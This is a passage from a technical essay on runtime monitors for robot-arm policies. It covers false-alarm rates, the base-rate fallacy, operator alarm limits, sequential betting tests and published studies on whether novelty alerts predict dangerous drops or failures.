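The table optimistically assumes that the monitor still catches nine harmful runs after the false-alarm rate falls. Reducing false alarms with a SafeZone requires enlarging the set, so the monitor may miss more harmful runs too. On the grid, an alert rate below 0.01% takes 180 states if the agent corrects drifts at once, but 420 states, nearly half the grid, if it corrects them at the end.

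People who judge a monitor by its detection rate and forget how rare harm is commit the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson illustrated this in computer security with an imagined small network that produces a million log records a day. It has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so only 20 of the million records belong to an intrusion. Even if the monitor detected every one of them, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real.

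Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit a detector's usefulness. He also expected false alarms to make operators stop paying attention. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

Stanton's experiment in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* complicates this. People had to pick out target alarms that made up 2%, 6% or 10% of all alarms, with new alarms arriving every one, four or eight seconds. How well they detected targets depended on the pace of the alarms but not on the share that were targets. This suggests that people can cope with a low share of real alarms if they have enough time. It doesn't show that they would keep looking unprompted after months of false alarms.

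A low share of real alerts may also be acceptable if responding causes little disruption. In the example above, the operator responds to about 112 alerts for each harmful run caught. If each response stops the arm for a minute and prevents the harm, the monitor is worth using when a harmful run would do more damage than losing about two hours of production. The same ratio is much harder to justify when each response is an emergency stop on a motorway.

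### How many alerts an operator can handle

The process industry has published limits on alarm rates. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) cites guidance from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, which recommends an average of at most one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, and a peak of at most ten in ten minutes. Actual averages were 1,200 a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. *Alarm management by numbers*, an article by the control-system supplier Emerson, gives 12 an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term, which is twice the recommended average.

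At 144 a day, an operator can handle 48 alerts in an eight-hour shift. If each assembly arm completes 1,000 runs per shift, the limit determines how many arms one person can supervise:

| Share of runs with an alert | Alerts per arm and shift | Arms per operator |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 0 |
| 4% | 40 | 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 48 |

The 20% row corresponds to the worst published grid result with 250 states. The 4% row is what the guarantee for Finding SafeZone allows when ρ and ε are both 1%. These figures may be optimistic because the limits come from plant control rooms, and inspecting a half-assembled product may take longer than responding to a typical plant alarm.

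The base-rate problem remains even when the number of alerts stays within the limit. The monitor that raises 1,009 alerts in 100,000 runs produces only about ten per shift, but the operator would see a true alert about once every 11 shifts.

The Energy Institute describes an overloaded alarm system at a gas plant in Australia, where operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. In September 1998, explosions there killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. During one incident, the plant's systems raised 8,500 alarms, about 12 every minute.

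It also describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms accounted for 85% of all alarm activity. Similarly, if a SafeZone leaves out a few fairly common states, those states may cause most of its alerts. An engineer can count how often each outside state triggers an alert, inspect the most frequent ones, and add the harmless ones to the set. Adding only a few states could greatly reduce the number of alerts, and "jammed" would stay outside however often it occurred.

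### When the policy or the environment changes

The alert rate measured before deployment applies only while new runs come from the same distribution as the old ones. Suppose an engineer on the grid example builds the 120-state set for the policy that corrects at once, and a software update then installs the policy that corrects at the end. The new policy reaches the goal just as quickly, but the alert rate rises from 0.4% to 43%.

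When the environment changes without an update, the rise in alerts can be a warning. A single alert is weak evidence of a change if 0.4% of normal runs raise one, but several within a few dozen runs suggest one. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every run would eventually produce a false warning, so the engineer needs a test that allows continuous checking.

The betting method from the barrier-certificate monitors works here too. Start with evidence of 1, multiply it by 20 after each run with an alert and by 0.92 after each run without one, and give a warning when it reaches 20. At an alert rate of 0.4%, the average multiplier is

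0.004 × 20 + 0.996 × 0.92 ≈ 0.996

This is below 1, so the chance of ever giving a false warning is at most 5%, as long as each run's chance of an alert stays at or below 0.4%. If the weakened motor raises that chance to 8%, the warning comes after about 25 runs on average.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) applies such bets to individual transitions, so its monitors can detect a change even when every state is familiar. The engineer provides a model that gives a range of probabilities for each possible next state. A bet assigns a multiplier to each of these states and is fair if the average multiplier is at most 1 for every set of probabilities within the ranges. The alarm threshold is again 20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

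In their example, an agent moves along a line of cells. The model assumes that each move succeeds with probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and that a failed move sends the agent the opposite way. An unmodelled wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%. A bet on a move to the right multiplies the evidence by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. The bet is fair because, even at the model's highest success probability, the expected multiplier is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, which is below 1. If the agent always moves right, the evidence reaches 20 after about 67 steps.

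A bolder bet multiplies the evidence by 1/0.85 after a success and by 0 after a slip. It is also fair, and with the wind its average multiplier is about 1.12, but after the first slip the evidence stays at 0. A good bet must therefore increase the logarithm of the evidence on average.

In practice, the monitor doesn't know about the wind and has to learn which bets work. How long that takes depends on the information it uses. Kurečka and colleagues compared several designs on a line of 13 cells, with an agent that moves left 90% of the time:

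| What the monitor uses | Average steps before an alarm |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities, as a reference | 130 |
| Positions of the current and next cells | 350 |
| How likely the model considered each outcome | 1,200 |
| Each transition separately | 2,100 |

The monitor that learns each transition separately is slow because it has to learn the effect of the same wind again in every cell. The monitor that uses only the model's probabilities fails completely if the agent moves left and right equally often, because the success rates of 95% and 55% then average to 75%, the middle of the model's range, and the two errors cancel out.

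The researchers also ran 925 test cases in 23 environments, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps per case. In the 148 cases where the model was correct, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. Of the runs in which a monitor given the true probabilities detected a mismatch, their new design, which spreads its bets over 300 rules, missed 5.0%. A monitor based on the model's probabilities missed 15.8%, and one that learned each transition separately missed 21.5%.

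Learning each transition separately worked badly on the grids unless the agent kept returning to a small set of states. A policy with a small SafeZone does keep returning to such a set, so this simple design may work better for it than it did on average.

Even 350 steps is longer than a run on Cohen and colleagues' grid, where the agent usually reaches the goal in about 36 steps. To detect a change of this size, the monitor has to combine evidence across runs. That works for detecting gradual wear but is too slow to stop a dangerous run, so such a test can only supplement a SafeZone monitor.

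Carrying evidence over delays the warning if the change comes late. In the test on alert counts, 100 normal runs without an alert reduce the evidence to about 0.0002. If the motor then weakens, the warning takes about 70 runs instead of 25. Restarting the test regularly prevents this, but each restart adds a risk of up to 5% of a false warning.

After a warning, the engineer has to find the cause before collecting new runs and rebuilding the set. If the cause was a harmless update, rebuilding until the alerts stop is the right response. But if a worn gripper caused the alerts, the new set would include the states that the wear produces, and the monitor would stop flagging the fault.

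## Whether leaving familiar states signals danger

Few alerts are of little use if they come on the wrong runs. Familiarity and harm are separate properties, so a run can combine them in four ways. Take an arm that has learned to carry a box of one size and weight to a goal, and a monitor that raises an alert when a run leaves the visited set:

| Run | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and harmless | The arm delivers the usual box | No alert, correctly |
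| Familiar and harmful | The arm lifts a much heavier box in the usual way and drops it | Miss |
| Unfamiliar and harmless | The box starts near the edge of the table, and the arm delivers it anyway | False alarm |
| Unfamiliar and harmful | A box twice the usual size slips out of the gripper | Correct alert, if it comes early enough |

The monitor fails to flag the heavy box and raises a false alarm for the box near the edge. Enlarging the set of usual states can remove the false alarm, but the monitor will still miss the heavy box because its states are already in the set.

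The heavy box is harder to deal with than harm the policy causes routinely. Someone can find routine harm by inspecting the set of usual states, but no list of states will show the box's weight if the state description omits it.

### Five altered environments

Haider and colleagues tested directly whether novelty alerts warn of danger, using the simulated pick-and-place arm described earlier. Its policy came from reinforcement learning. In the training environment it completed the task in 99 of 100 runs and never dropped the box dangerously. The researchers then changed one thing at a time and ran the frozen policy 100 times with each change:

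| Change | Task completed | Dangerous drops | Drops that stopping the arm would prevent | Average warning needed, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in every dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 12.6 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 18.9 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16.3 |
| Box starts near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Box slides at a constant speed | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20.2 |

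Unfamiliar conditions were more dangerous. Of the 500 altered runs, 198 (40%) included a dangerous drop, compared with none of the 100 unaltered runs. But the other 302 altered runs had no such drop, so even if a monitor recognised altered environments perfectly, 60% of its alerts would be false alarms for danger.

The last two columns come from the backward replays described earlier, which find each drop's deadline, the last moment when stopping the arm would still prevent it. An alert after the deadline is useless if the only response is to stop the arm. The method needs a simulator that repeats a run exactly, so that two replays differ only in when the arm stops.

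### The same detectors, scored in two ways

Haider and colleagues compared three detectors, all fitted to 100 runs from the training environment. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the closest visited state, which makes it the most like a SafeZone. The LSTM, a neural network with a memory of earlier steps, predicts several steps ahead and uses the prediction error as its score. PEDM, the ensemble from the section on unusual runs, predicts only the next state.

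The researchers first tested how well the detectors spotted a changed environment. They labelled every step of an altered run as abnormal, even if the arm hadn't touched the box yet and the run ended well. With these labels, the detectors performed almost equally well, with an average AUROC of 0.90 for nearest neighbour, 0.89 for the LSTM and 0.90 for PEDM (0.5 is chance level).

They then set each detector's threshold so that 99% of normal steps stayed below it, and counted a drop as caught only if the alert came before the deadline.

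| Change | Drops caught in time, nearest neighbour | Drops caught in time, PEDM | Harmless runs flagged, nearest neighbour | Harmless runs flagged, PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Heavy box | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Sphere | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Box near the edge | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Sliding box | 0.18 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

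The LSTM averaged 0.55 and 0.84. On the sphere, all three detectors had an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98, but the nearest-neighbour detector and the LSTM often raised the alert only after the drop.

In absolute numbers, nearest neighbour caught 90 of the 198 drops in time and flagged 246 of the 302 harmless altered runs. PEDM caught 122 of the drops in time and flagged 227 of the harmless altered runs.

The averages slightly understate how well the detectors performed. Stopping the arm at any point would not have prevented 47 of the drops, so even a perfect detector would average only 0.84. Of the 151 preventable drops, nearest neighbour caught about 60% and PEDM about 81%.

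Nearest neighbour flagged a larger share of harmless runs than it caught of dangerous ones. This doesn't mean it does worse than chance, because an alert at any point in a harmless run counts as a false alarm, while a late alert on a dangerous run counts as a miss. Still, once the environment had changed, an alert was of very little use in predicting whether that run would end in a drop.

### Why the heavy box escaped notice

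Nearest neighbour caught only three of the 30 drops with the heavy box. The 25 numbers in the state describe the goal and the position and movement of the gripper and the box, but not the box's weight. Until the arm tries to lift the box, the run looks like any other. Afterwards, the box may move differently while each of its positions and speeds, taken alone, is still ordinary.

PEDM did better because it compares what happens with what the arm's commands normally achieve, but it still caught only 13 of the 30 drops. Stopping the arm an average of about 19 steps before the drop would have prevented all 30, so the weak point here was the monitor, whereas with the sliding box it was largely the fallback.

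The ranking reversed when the box started near the edge. Nearest neighbour caught all 11 preventable drops because the box's position is extreme from the first step. PEDM caught nine because the arm and the box still move predictably from an unusual starting point.

An engineer could add the load on the gripper to the state. The state would then probably become unfamiliar as soon as the arm started to lift the heavy box. But the engineer has to anticipate that weight matters, and learning from normal runs was supposed to make such foresight unnecessary.

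### Limits of the test

The study covers one policy on one simulated task. The researchers chose the disturbances, some of them extreme, so the 40% figure is not an estimate of how dangerous unfamiliar conditions are in a factory. A box 5% heavier than usual would presumably cause fewer drops and be harder to detect.

The required warning time depends on the fallback, which here was to freeze the arm. Lowering the box gently instead might save some boxes even when the warning came after the measured deadline, as well as some that freezing could never save.

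It is unclear how often these detectors would interrupt normal runs. The thresholds allowed alerts on 1% of normal steps, which is compatible with almost any alert rate per run, as the previous section explained. The published false-positive rates don't resolve this, because they appear to cover only altered runs. Nearest neighbour's rate was 1.00 with the large box and 0.40 with the heavy one, which would be impossible if both figures included the same 100 unaltered runs.

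None of the detectors was a SafeZone either. Unlike nearest neighbour, a SafeZone leaves out the states of some normal runs, so on the same task it would probably give somewhat earlier alerts and more false ones. The heavy box would still be a problem for both, because they use only the current state.

### Newer tests that count failures

Some recent comparisons still score detectors on novelty. Mittag and colleagues label every step after an injected fault as abnormal, even if the fault does no harm. In their test of 15 detectors, the one most like a SafeZone measured how far the state and action were from the policy's usual region. It had an AUROC of 0.862, but that score doesn't measure how well it detects danger.

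In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) labelled runs by whether the robot completed its task. Their policies learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. In three simulated tasks, the researchers ran each policy in its familiar set-up and in altered ones, with changes such as different object sizes or target positions. In the altered set-ups, the success rate fell from 89% to 57% for sorting blocks, from 60% to 36% for stacking them, and from 40% to 29% for pushing a T-shaped object into place.

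Even a perfect novelty detector would be a mediocre failure detector for these policies. If a monitor flagged every run with an altered set-up and no others, it would catch about 77% of all failures but also interrupt about 62% of all successes. On the T-shaped object, it would miss nearly half of the failures, because the policy failed in 90 of its 150 familiar runs.

A real detector raised false alarms more often. It grouped observations from successful runs into clusters and measured how far new observations were from the nearest cluster, much like a coarse version of nearest neighbour. On average across five tasks, it flagged 99% of failed runs but also 76% of successful ones.

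Römer and colleagues reduced the false alarms by adding a second condition. Their monitor, FIPER, raises an alert only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy also seems undecided about what to do. To measure indecision, FIPER draws many possible action sequences from the policy for the same observation, sorts the actions at each step into cells, and calculates the entropy

E = −Σ p · log₂ p

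where p is the share of sampled actions in a cell. If half of the actions go left around an obstacle and half go right, the entropy is 1 bit, which is normal for a task with two good solutions. If they spread evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits.

FIPER caught 92% of failures and flagged 35% of successes. The idea is sensible, because a policy that can handle an unfamiliar box should still have a few clear options. However, the researchers chose the length of the averaging window and the type of threshold using results on the same tasks, so the figures for all the methods may be optimistic. The cluster detector also did slightly better than FIPER on the block-stacking task. FIPER's second condition could never hold for a policy that always returns the same action for the same state, because such a policy has an entropy of zero.

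Novelty scores did even worse on fast movements. In *PREFAIL* (2026), Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues studied an arm that carries an object on a flat plate, without gripping it, as fast as its joints allow. Detectors based on five novelty scores caught every failure, but only about 37% to 39% of their alerts were correct in simulation and about half on a real robot. In each case, the detector must have flagged every run, because it missed no failures and its share of correct alerts equals the share of all runs it classified correctly.

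Shangguan and colleagues also measured the last moment at which an emergency stop keeps the object on the plate, including on the real robot. They replayed each failing run and used binary search, trying a later stop if the object stayed on and an earlier one if it fell. This takes far fewer replays than going back one step at a time, but it assumes that if stopping works at one moment, it also works at every earlier moment. That may not always hold, because a sudden stop at high speed could itself throw the object off.

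### Whether acting on an alert helps

An alert before the deadline still isn't worth acting on if the response costs more than it saves. *RESCUE* (2026) examines this for two robot policies that follow written instructions, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tasks. The researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every eight or ten steps. They then restored each of the saved states they examined at least four times per response, with small random disturbances to the arm's movements, and tried two responses:

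- **Continue.** The policy carries on as before.
- **Recover.** The arm freezes, puts down whatever it is holding, and pulls back. The policy then resumes.

The researchers counted a state as recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the chance of success within the time left was at least 50%. They simulated 128,340 continuations in total.

In the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, 66 of 481 runs failed. A saved state counted as recoverable if the run had at least an even chance of succeeding from there. Only 14 of the failed runs had a recoverable state if the policy continued. With the recovery routine as a second option, 34 did, and the median last recoverable state came at about step 64 of 220. The other 32 had no recoverable state with either response, so no alert could have reliably rescued them.

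Recovery did not always work better than continuing. For π0.5, each worked for 25 of 55 failures. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, recovery made fewer failures recoverable than continuing did (43 of 51 compared with 50 of 51 in one test). In eight of 20 runs that the researchers sampled more heavily, the chance of recovery rose again later in the run. A deadline therefore depends on the response as well as the run, and it may not be a single moment.

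The researchers then worked out how many false alarms an operator could afford if every alert stopped the run and reset the robot. The highest false-alarm rate at which this breaks even with never intervening is

f* = p/(1 − p) · d · c · (T − t)/K

Here p is the share of runs that fail, and d is the share of failing runs that the monitor stops. The cost of one step is c, the length of a failing run is T, and the time of the alert is t. K is the net cost of a false alarm, including the reset and a new attempt. The researchers set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1.

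For OpenVLA-OFT, a failing run wastes about 0.23 resets' worth of time, and a false alarm wastes about 1.24. In 1,000 runs with 137 failures, a perfect detector that stopped every failure immediately would save about 31 resets' worth of time. False alarms on 25 successful runs, or 2.9% of them, would cancel that saving. The paper gives a range of 2.8% to 3.3% for this break-even rate, depending on which runs are interrupted and when, and 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5.

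Real monitors needed a lower false-alarm rate to be worth using. One that counts how long the robot's hand has barely moved stopped 88% of the OpenVLA-OFT failures, but on average only at step 133. Because it stopped them so late, its false-alarm rate had to be at most 1.0% for it to be worth using, and the actual rate was 7.3%. In the main tests, none of the monitors was shown to do better than never intervening. Replacing the reset with the recovery routine shrank their disadvantage by a factor of three to 13, but still didn't establish a benefit. For weakened policies, which fail more often, a monitor trained on failures beat never intervening in three of six evaluations.

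Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, five standard measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 cases, but cost favoured them in none of 15. Every failed run lasted until the step limit, so a score based only on elapsed time could separate failures from successes perfectly.

*RESCUE* provides less evidence about danger than these numbers may suggest. None of its monitors flags states for being unfamiliar, and in its failures the robots run out of time rather than break something. The break-even rate changes quickly once failures do damage. If each OpenVLA-OFT failure also caused damage worth one reset, and a perfect detector prevented it, the same calculation would allow false alarms on about 14% of successful runs. For damage worth ten resets, it would allow them on about 57%.

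### Reviewing what earlier tests did not cover

Defenders of novelty alerts can argue that an alert doesn't have to predict harm. Earlier tests cover only familiar states, so nobody knows how the policy will behave outside them, and someone should check a run that leaves them even if it ends well. Agia writes that robot policies become unreliable and hard to predict in unfamiliar situations. Haider and colleagues consider a strict definition that counts everything absent from training as unknown. They call it very limiting but perhaps the most appealing for safety, since it confines the policy to behaviour people have already seen.

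These findings support the claim that test results don't carry over. Dangerous drops rose from none in 100 runs to 40% on average, and success fell in all three of Römer and colleagues' simulated tasks. An operator who relied on the original 99% success rate when larger boxes arrived would have been badly wrong.

This supports reviewing each new condition, but not each run. The operator learns from the first alert on a larger box that something has changed. Once someone has tested the policy with that box, further alerts about it add almost nothing. The operator can then either add the new states to the set or keep such boxes away from the arm. Grouping alerts by likely cause would make the 302 harmless altered runs much less of a burden, since they come from only five changes.

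The argument is weaker as a reason to stop runs automatically. The figures here exclude the sliding box, which can fall even if the arm never moves. In the other four altered environments, nearest neighbour interrupted 214 harmless runs and caught 78 drops in time, or about 2.7 interruptions for each drop. Refusing to handle any altered object would have interrupted 270 harmless runs and prevented about 124 drops, or 2.2 for each. Nearest neighbour therefore interrupted more harmless runs per drop prevented than a blanket refusal would have, while PEDM interrupted slightly fewer, at 1.9.

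Whether two or three needless stops are too many depends on how much harm a drop would do. Römer and colleagues contrast surgical assistance, where early warnings may justify more false alarms, with logistics, where a misplaced object is often harmless and a person has to check every alert. A warehouse might reasonably log novelty alerts and stop the arm only when there is a second reason to, such as a broken written rule.

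The defence also assumes that earlier tests cover the familiar states, and the heavy box is a serious counterexample. Nobody had tested the policy with a box 20 times heavier, so by this argument all 100 of those runs needed a review. Yet nearest neighbour raised no alert on 42 of the 70 harmless runs, and gave a timely warning of only three of the 30 drops. Earlier tests cover a run through familiar states only if everything the state description leaves out is unchanged from testing.
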